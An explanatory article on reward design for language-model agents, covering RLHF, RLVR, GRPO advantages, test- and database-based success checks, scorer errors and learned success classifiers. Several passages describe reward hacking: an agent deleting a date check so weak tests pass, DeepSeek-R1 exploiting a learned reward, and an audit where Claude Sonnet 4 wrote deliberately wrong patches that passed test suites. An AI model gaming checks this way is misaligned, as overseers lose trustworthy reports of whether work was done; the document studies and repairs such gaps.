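# Reward design for language-model agents: rule-based task checks, learned reward models and intermediate rewards

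## How an agent's attempt becomes a training signal

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers can turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a shell or a web browser, and adding each tool's output to its text, so that it can work on a task over many turns. They improve agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward design means deciding how to compute that score. Because training relies mainly on the score to represent what the developer wanted, gaps and mistakes in it also affect how the agent behaves.

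### Two agents and their tasks

Two invented tasks illustrate the process. In the first, a user complains that a Python library's date-checking function rejects 29 February 2024, a real date. A coding agent receives the complaint and access to a shell. It lists the files, opens the calendar module, finds a faulty leap-year rule, edits the line, runs the library's own tests and submits the patch. A program then copies the patched code onto a clean machine and runs more tests, which the agent never saw. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

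In the second task, a browsing agent works in a copy of an online shop. It must order two black ink cartridges for a certain printer and send them to the Leeds office. The agent searches, opens a product page, sets the quantity, picks an address and confirms the order. A program then checks the shop's database for one new order with the right product number, quantity and address.

A rollout is the agent's complete attempt, from the instruction to the submitted patch or the confirmed order. The policy is the model being trained, which gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each next action $a$ in a state $s$, where the state includes all the text so far. The terminal reward is the single score at the end, and the scorer is the program or model that produces it. Much of the literature calls the scorer a "verifier". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang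 and Lin, 2026) defines such a reward as zero at every step except the last, where it is $R(x, y)$ for the prompt $x$ and the complete response $y$. Under this definition, a coding agent may take forty turns before it receives any reward.

### RLHF: a reward learned from preferences

A program can compare an order with a row in a database, but it cannot easily tell a helpful answer from a vague one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed around goals like helpfulness, which people can recognise more easily than they can specify.

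The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind the InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next token. Finally, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to produce answers with higher scores.

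Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

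Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a 1 from the date tests means that the tests passed.

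The InstructGPT reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labelers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for a held-out group. These figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. Still, a policy trained against such a model is optimized for a reward that disagrees with a given labeler on more than a quarter of comparisons.

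For this reason RLHF does not maximise the learned score alone. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If training has made a response twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty lowers the response's reward by about 0.15.

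*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Experiments supported the second reason. When the researchers weakened the penalty and optimised harder, human preference for the summaries eventually fell, but the preference predicted by the reward model did not. This effect is known as overoptimisation.

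### RLVR: a program in place of the reward model

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The procedure keeps the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and replaces the reward model with a function that a program computes:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

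The team set $\alpha = 10$ and trained with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, for which the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the key. The other half set explicit constraints on the response, and a separate small function checked each constraint. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the program's result on grade-school mathematics, but the program's result alone worked better.

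The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI then applied the idea at a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute. It did use them for general requests such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

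Pan and colleagues observe that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm. In principle, then, moving from mathematics to agents only requires changing the check, from whether the final number matches to whether the tests pass or the order is in the database. Lambert describes how reasoning models developed into coding agents while developers used more compute for the reinforcement-learning phase, often training several specialists separately before merging their skills into one model.

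The foundational results, however, come from single answers. In the usual RLHF setting, an episode consists of one prompt and one completion, and the model's output does not change its environment. By contrast, a coding agent's third command runs in a repository that its second command has changed. Even the supervised data for DeepSeek-R1 consisted mostly of single-turn exchanges, which DeepSeek acknowledged might limit the model in longer conversations. The same formulas apply to agents, but the AIME results do not show how well the training works for them.

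### From eight scores to an update

A reward of 1 carries little information until the algorithm knows what to expect. If the policy nearly always fixes this kind of bug, another fix teaches it little; if it almost never does, the successful rollout deserves a lot of weight. PPO handles this by training a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and attempts the same task several times instead. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\operatorname{sd}(r)$, and rollout $i$ earns $r_i$, then its advantage is

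$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single batch can shift the policy.

If the coding agent attempts the date bug eight times and two patches pass, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful rollout receives $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failed one $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Using a reward of 10 for success instead of 1, as the Tülu team did, would change neither value, because it multiplies the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation by ten.

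The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the weight shifts towards whichever result is rarer:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
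| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Eight identical rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update, whether the agent always failed or always succeeded. If the loss includes a KL term, that term can still pull the policy slightly back towards its starting point.

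The eight rollouts in a group often all succeed or all fail. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$ and the rollouts are independent, this happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is 10% for $p = 0.25$ but 66% for $p = 0.05$, so on hard tasks most of the computation produces no training signal. Some variants of GRPO discard these groups.

GRPO can take its rewards from a learned model instead of a program, as *DeepSeekMath* did. A learned model rarely gives two rollouts the same score, so a group almost always yields an update. But dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences. Eight equally bad patches with scores between 0.101 and 0.108 would produce advantages about as large as those in a group that includes real successes.

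When an attempt has several turns, training also needs a rule for which turns get credit. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach of MemAgent, a system that reads a long document in chunks. Each multi-turn rollout receives one reward at the end, and the algorithm copies the resulting advantage to every earlier turn and to every token in each turn. In the date-bug example, a successful agent that spent six turns reading irrelevant files gets +1.73 for each of them, the same as for the turn that repaired the leap-year rule. An agent that found the right line but mistyped the edit gets −0.58 for finding it. Some of these errors average out over many rollouts, because useful turns appear more often in successful attempts, but this is a slow and noisy way to learn which action mattered. That is the main argument for adding step rewards, which score intermediate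 actions.

### When the score is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the scorer makes no mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of scorers that do, and separates the errors by direction.

A false positive is a failed rollout that the scorer rewards. Suppose one of the six failing agents deletes the date function's check instead of repairing it. The function now accepts 29 February 2024 but also 30 February, and the patch passes if the hidden tests contain only valid dates. The group then appears to have three successes, each with an advantage of +1.29. With a correct scorer, the bad patch would have received −0.58 and the two correct repairs +1.73 each. If all eight agents had failed, the deletion would have been the only apparent success, with an advantage of +2.65. False positives therefore have the largest effect on tasks that the policy cannot yet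 do.

A false negative is a successful rollout that the scorer rejects. In mathematics, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". The browsing agent's purchase could also be rejected if it ordered one twin pack of cartridges. The Leeds office would get what it needed, but the program checks for a quantity of two under the single cartridge's product number, so the update would make a good purchase less likely next time. Together, the two error rates determine how much of the true signal survives, as measured by Youden's index, $J$.

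Reward hacking is a pattern of behaviour in which the policy raises its reward without doing the intended task. A single false positive is not reward hacking, but it can lead to it if the policy can exploit the error repeatedly. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which the reward from a learned model of helpfulness rose during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, declined. DeepSeek-AI found that longer exposure to preference-based rewards could lead to hacking, so it used them only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

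*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts two kinds of scorer, a learned judge and a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Anyone building a scorer has to choose between them, and both are imperfect. A program checks little, but predictably. The same patch in the same environment should get the same verdict, and a developer can read the tests to find out what they cover. They do not cover whether the patch is readable or whether the agent described its change honestly. A learned model can score such things, but it is an approximation fitted to a limited sample of judgments, and optimisation drives the policy towards outputs that the sample did not contain.

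A program scores attempts predictably but not always correctly. The patch that deletes the date check will pass those tests every time, but a developer can find the gap in the tests by reading their code and close it by adding a test for 30 February. Scoring by program works only where the program can observe the result that matters, such as the database row left by an order for ink cartridges. No such record shows whether a hotel would suit a family with a small child, so the developer has to get that judgment from somewhere else.

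## Building a rule-based success check

To reward a coding agent, a developer needs real bugs and a program that checks whether each one is fixed. GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code, has many of both. A contributor who fixes a bug there usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge. Many pull requests link to the issue that reported the bug and include new tests with the fix. The issue can then serve as the agent's instruction, and the tests can score its work. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They recommend test results as the primary reward for such tasks wherever a repository has tests, with other signals, such as similarity to a reference patch, used only in support.

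### From a pull request to a reward

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba automated this conversion. A language model first splits the pull request into a fix patch, which changes the source code, and a test patch, which changes the tests. The pipeline discards any pull request without tests. It then restores the repository to its state before the fix and applies the test patch alone.

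Next, a building agent installs the project's dependencies and writes a script called `evaluation.sh`. The script usually runs the tests from the pull request, but the agent may write its own tests if those are hard to launch. It returns an exit code of zero for a pass and any other number for a failure. The reward depends only on this exit code, so the same training system can score a Python library and a Rust program. A patch that passes nine tests out of ten gets no reward unless the developer adds partial credit.

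The pipeline accepts a script only if it distinguishes the old code from the repaired code. Let $B$ be the buggy repository and $F$ the fixed one, both with the new tests in place, and let $e$ be the exit code. The script must satisfy

$$e(B) \neq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad e(F) = 0$$

For the date library, the script has to fail while the function still rejects 29 February 2024 and pass once the maintainers' repair is applied. If it fails both times, the installation is probably broken, and if it passes both times, the tests never reach the bug. The building agent has tools to switch between the two states, and it can revise and retry a script that gives the wrong results, within a limit of about 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

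A script can meet both conditions without running any of the project's code, for example by using the search tool `grep` to look for the corrected leap-year line in the source file, which is absent before the fix and present after it. Such a script would reject a correct fix that was written differently, and it would accept the right line pasted into a function that nothing calls. The pipeline therefore has a language model read every script and reject those that search the source instead of executing it. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the code before the fix from the code after it in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% when the text-searching scripts were excluded.

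Chen and colleagues built 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, starting with about 33.3 million pull requests. After removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for the starting model, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using the pass/fail result as the reward. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real issues in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

The acceptance rule tries each script on only two versions of the code, but agents in training will submit thousands of others. Passing the rule does not show that a script would accept other correct repairs or reject wrong ones, such as the patch that deletes the date check.

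### Checking answers, pages and databases

Web tasks rarely come with tests, so someone has to write each check by hand. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, did so for 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Five of their examples show the range of checks:

| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is exactly "Samantha Jones" |
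| Find the name and email address for a phone number | The answer contains both the name and the address |
| Compare walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges the answer equivalent to the reference times |
| Open the merge requests assigned to me | The browser's final address is the expected one |
| Post a question about needing a car in New York | The newest post is in the right forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

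The first three checks compare the agent's answer with a reference. If the reference is "Samantha Jones", an exact match rejects "The customer is Samantha Jones". A containment check accepts that sentence, but it also accepts a list of every customer in the shop. The third check uses a language model to match answers that mean the same thing, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes", so it is not strictly rule-based.

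The last two checks inspect what the agent did to the site. A small program called a locator fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's programming interface (API) or a script that reads one element of a page. The check then tests that content for the required values. The agent's route does not matter, so it can reach the posting form through a menu or by typing the address. Zhou and colleagues also included impossible tasks, such as finding a telephone number that the shop does not publish, for which the agent should answer "N/A".

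Strict conditions reject a good deal of successful work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on a 165-task subset of WebArena. People then reviewed the rollouts that the automatic checks had failed and found 47 in which the agent had completed the task. Correcting these results raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the configuration, so the checks had missed 15.5% to 24.6% of the verified successes. Some answers were right but in the wrong format, and some agents finished the task but then ended the episode with an action that the checker could not handle. AgentRewardBench, an earlier study of web-agent evaluators, also found that rule-based checks can under-report success. Gan and colleagues corrected only failures, so their audit does not show how many rollouts the checks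 wrongly passed.

A revised release, WebArena Verified, addresses some of these problems. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it has audited tasks and reference answers, and its evaluators are deterministic, so they always give the same verdict on the same evidence. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that for some tasks the evidence is now the browser's network traffic, which ties the check to agents that work through a browser. To compare a browser agent with one that calls the sites' APIs directly, that paper kept the original checks on answers and final states for tasks that had used them.

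### Checking that nothing else changed

Suppose the agent in the printer-cartridge task places the right order and also changes the account's default address to Leeds. The order passes the database check, but the customer's next purchase may go to the wrong city.

Computer scientists divide the specification of a task into two parts. The postcondition states what must be true at the end, and the frame condition restricts what else may change. With $s_0$ and $s_T$ as the first and last states, and $\Delta(s_0, s_T)$ as the set of changes between them, a complete check would compute

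$$R = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{postcondition holds in } s_T\big] \times \mathbf{1}\big[\Delta(s_0, s_T) \subseteq \text{permitted changes}\big]$$

where each bracket is worth 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The WebArena checks in the table cover only the first bracket.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested both brackets on two benchmarks that developers also use for training. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps through APIs. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and place orders on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich took each benchmark's own correct solution, changed one action, ran the result and examined the stored data before running the benchmark's success check. AppWorld's postcondition checks rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. The other nine were harmless because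 the field left blank already had the requested value by default.

The tests missed some unrequested changes. One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, and Abrich's altered version sent one of them twice. It still passed every test, because the tests match requests to coworkers but don't count them. A task that adds songs to a queue had the same gap. Duplicates passed in six of the 48 tasks, which came from two of the 16 templates. Adding one line to each template's tests to require the exact number of new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

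WorkArena's check for unrequested changes can miss them because it stores its evidence on the page. A script sets a flag when the agent fills a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the checker only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field. Checking after every entry caught the extra field in most orderings, but a text box registers a change only when the cursor leaves it, so all eight runs that filled a text or reference field last still received full reward. A repaired copy that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

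Three published training methods compute their rewards from the tests of an AppWorld task set that includes the dinner task. Under GRPO, a run with a duplicate request that passes the same tests as a clean run would get the same advantage. Training would therefore neither favour duplicates over clean runs nor discourage them. Of 249 baseline AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 issued the same request twice, though all 29 failed the tests. Abrich trained no model and chose the alterations by hand after reading the checkers' code, so the counts show that the loopholes exist, but not how often agents would trigger them.

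A developer could compare the whole final database with an expected one instead of adding a count to every template. This catches changes nobody thought to forbid, but it needs a list of fields that may legitimately vary, such as timestamps. It also has to allow for tasks with several acceptable outcomes, such as ordering either one twin pack or two cartridges.

### Results from a terminal check alone

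Even with these imperfections, a single success-or-failure reward can teach an agent a great deal. In *WEBAGENT-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on WebArena without a learned reward model or step rewards. They first trained the models to imitate 9,460 recorded demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. They then applied a multi-turn version of GRPO to 647 tasks, using the benchmark's default checks to assign a reward of 1 or 0. They tested the models on the other 165 tasks, known as WebArena-Lite.

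| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

Imitation accounts for half of Qwen's improvement and a third of Llama's. When Wei and colleagues skipped it, reinforcement learning left the Qwen model slightly worse than before, probably because the model produced so many malformed actions that it rarely earned a reward. This is plausible under GRPO because, if the success rate were 6.1% on every task, 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, compared with 17% at a rate of 20%.

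WebRL, an earlier method that trains a model to judge outcomes, had reached 42.4% with the same Llama model. The simple check therefore matched a more elaborate reward, although the two methods also use different algorithms. The same checks scored the agent in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning which answer formats the checks accept.

The Llama result is still high for this benchmark. In the 2026 audit by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored between 26.1% and 30.9% on the automatic checks and up to 38.2% after human correction. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports between 20.3% and 36.4% for the agents it compares. These figures do not show that the Llama model, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, is the better agent, because it had practised on hundreds of tasks from the same websites. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt and the number of actions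 allowed. For example, OpenAI's older o3 model scored 39.4% in the set-up used by Wei and colleagues. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

Coding agents have made more progress with the same kind of reward. The Qwen team applied its SWE-Universe method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

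### Tests that demand unstated details

OpenAI tried to remove bad tests from SWE-bench by creating SWE-bench Verified. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and kept 500. Each problem has tests that should fail before the repair and pass after it, plus regression tests that should pass both times and check that other features still work.

Even so, many defects survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82. That is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362.

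The most common defect, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforces a detail missing from the instruction. In one problem, the task is to make the code-analysis tool pylint read Python's type hints when it draws class diagrams. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A working fix that gives the function a different name fails as soon as the tests load.

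In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the instruction left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one function, but the benchmark's instruction describes only the third. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Both defects produce false negatives, which can make GRPO penalize correct repairs. Suppose eight agents all repair pylint correctly, but only one passes because it happens to choose the name `get_annotation`. That agent gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. The model may also recall the name instead of guessing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that later appeared in the release notes of the web framework Django. Training on such problems can reward familiarity with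 a project's history more than skill at repairing code.

OpenAI recommended that developers move to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human judgment flagged 200 tasks, and a separate review by software engineers flagged 249. Part of the trouble is that the tests come from pull requests. Contributors write these tests to confirm one particular change, which they and the reviewers already know, so they have no reason to allow for every other way of solving the problem.

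### Tests that cover too little, and their repair

Tests can also be too lenient. In 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the engineers most often named low test coverage as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for the automated pipeline. Lenient tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because a wrong patch that passes looks like any other success.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for each task, then ran the task's own test suite on them to see whether any would pass. In later rounds, the model used the logs of its failed attempts to find gaps in the tests. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. On nine of those 14 tasks, a wrong patch passed in the first round. The search cost $6.04 in model fees.

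The sample came from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the rate may not hold for the rest. In a smaller sample from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, a wrong patch passed on four of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. Rajan also compared 134 published submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found pass rates about 14 points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on the others, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. Some of those passes may be wrong patches, but the weakly tested tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings don't reflect. Either way, ordinary mistakes can pass weak tests even if the agent isn't deliberately exploiting them.

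A natural repair is to have a language model write a test that the wrong patch would fail. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks, and a second language model acting as a judge approved the repairs on 10 of them. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked as intended, and six failed on the correct solution. One of them, for a Django function that converts special characters into HTML codes, checked for the opposite conversion.

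Rajan then added a gate that runs every new test on the correct solution before the judge evaluates it. The gate rejected 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. With retries after each rejection, the loop repaired nine of the 11 tasks for $3.60. Rajan estimates that the gate would have repaired only three without retries.

The gate confirms that the test passes on correct code, which is half of the SWE-Universe rule. The judge still decides whether the test would fail on the wrong patch, but running the test on that patch would be more reliable. A new test can also pass on the maintainers' solution but reject a different correct one, so a careless repair can replace a false positive with a false negative.

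### Unclear instructions and tasks that nobody solves

Sometimes the instruction is incomplete or doesn't match the tests. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives several examples from pull requests. One instruction consists of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for two other operators. Another refers the reader to a private Slack channel. A third describes an import error, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so they would pass a patch that leaves the error in place. In a fourth example, the expected output contains a spelling mistake, so an agent that spells the word correctly fails.

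The team built a filter to find such tasks. A language model with access to the repository reads the instruction and the tests, runs commands where necessary, and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The filter repeats this several times and takes the majority verdict. In one version, the model also sees worked examples and the maintainers' patch. Against human labels, this version had 100% precision and 83.1% recall on clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall on the match between instruction and tests.

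If "clear" and "matching" are the positive labels, as their names suggest, every instruction the filter labelled clear was clear, but it discarded about a sixth of the clear ones. Of the tasks whose tests it accepted as matching, roughly a quarter did not match. Judging whether the tests match is harder because the model has to work out what they exercise, which may depend on code in many files.

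The filter also helps to explain tasks that the policy never solves. It is tempting to treat these as the most difficult tasks and therefore the most useful for training. Suppose, though, that a share $b$ of all tasks are broken so badly that no honest solution passes, and that the policy fails every attempt on a share $h$ of the sound tasks. Then

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{never solved}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)\,h}$$

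With $b = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$, 18% of the never-solved tasks are broken. If the policy improves until $h = 0.1$, that share rises to 53%, and at $h = 0.02$ it is 85%. The share rises because a better policy solves more of the hard tasks, while the broken ones stay unsolved. This helps explain why OpenAI found so many defects in the problems that o3 could not solve reliably.

The Qwen team observed the same pattern when it ran one of its models several times on each task in SWE-rebench, another collection of real issues. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. In GRPO, a group with no successes produces no update, so the unsolved tasks mostly waste computation. Inspecting their instructions and tests is better than dropping them all, which would also remove tasks that are sound but difficult.

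The team's internal model scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro when trained on filtered tasks than when trained on unfiltered ones, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering, but the comparison used only one model, and OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro broken.

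## Building a learned reward model or a judge

Some tasks produce nothing that a rule-based check can inspect. An agent that books a hotel on a live website leaves no record that the developer can query, and many repositories have no tests for the behaviour a user wants changed. In these cases, the developer can use a neural network to read and score the rollout.

Learned scorers differ in the labels behind them and in how much of a rollout they see:

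| Design | Labels | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | People's choices between responses to the same prompt | The prompt and one response | A number that means something only beside other numbers |
| Success classifier | Pass or fail for each rollout, often from tests | The whole rollout, including tool outputs | A probability of success |
| Judge | None if only prompted; a stronger judge's verdicts if distilled | Whatever the developer puts in the prompt | A verdict or grade, often with reasons |

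A preference model, the reward model used in RLHF, suits short answers, which people can compare quickly. Comparing two coding rollouts of forty turns each takes far longer. Its scores are also relative, so the better of two failed patches gets the higher score even though neither fixes the bug. A success classifier avoids both problems because a test run can label each rollout separately. A judge is the quickest to set up, since a general language model needs only a prompt. If the judge is too slow or expensive, the developer can distil it by training a smaller model to reproduce its verdicts.

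### Training a success classifier on test results

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a success classifier for coding agents. They collected more than 400,000 rollouts, of up to 100 turns each, from Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder on tasks from four public collections. Many failed, broke off or contained bad tool calls, which left about 100,000 for training.

Tests supplied the labels. If the agent's patch passed the task's tests, the rollout got the label YES, and otherwise it got NO.

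The classifier started as Qwen3-30B-A3B, an ordinary language model. Its input contains the whole interaction, including every tool call and its output, followed by the final patch and the question of whether the assistant resolved the user's request. The model learns to predict the one-token answer just as it would any other token. Training on 100,000 rollouts took about 20 hours on four machines with H100 processors.

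A bare YES or NO would discard information, because the model also gives a probability for each answer. If $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the logarithms of the two probabilities, the score is

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y} + e^{\ell_n}} = \sigma(\ell_y - \ell_n)$$

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same function $\sigma$ to compare two responses, but here it compares two verdicts on one rollout, so the score can be read on its own as the model's estimate of a 75% chance that the tests would pass.

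That estimate concerns the tests, but the classifier is trained on their results and so learns their errors. It could in principle learn that deleting a date check doesn't fix it. But if the tests in the training data pass such patches, those rollouts are labelled YES, and the classifier learns to approve them. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong. They removed tasks on which no attempt had succeeded, because overly strict tests or vague instructions often explain such failures, and they expected a large, varied dataset to average out the remaining errors.

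This is plausible for faults specific to one task. When a test requires a function name that isn't in the instruction, nothing in the rollout shows why a working patch failed, so the classifier can learn little from the error. It can, however, learn the pattern in faults that recur across many tasks. The filter also doesn't help with lenient tests, because tasks with them have plenty of apparent successes.

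### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Developers often evaluate a scorer by having it choose among finished attempts. The agent tries each task 32 times, the scorer picks the attempt it rates highest, and the developer counts how many of the chosen patches pass. Shum and colleagues found that this test can be misleading when the scorer will be used as a training reward. Two of their early classifiers improved the agent's results in this test by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but when used as rewards, one supported steady learning and the other made training collapse.

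Choosing the best attempt depends only on which rollout comes top, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every rollout in the group. The researchers therefore added two measures. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(r(\tau_+) > r(\tau_-)\big)$$

If three successful patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a success and a failure. The success scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

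The second measure, expected calibration error (ECE), tests whether the scores work as probabilities. It sorts $n$ rollouts into ten bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its rollouts that passed:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average score in bin $m$ and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that passed. If 20% of rollouts fall in the top bin with an average score of 0.95, but only 70% of them pass, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the error. A scorer needs both properties. One that gave every rollout the agent's average success rate would have no calibration error but would be useless, because its scores would not distinguish successes from failures.

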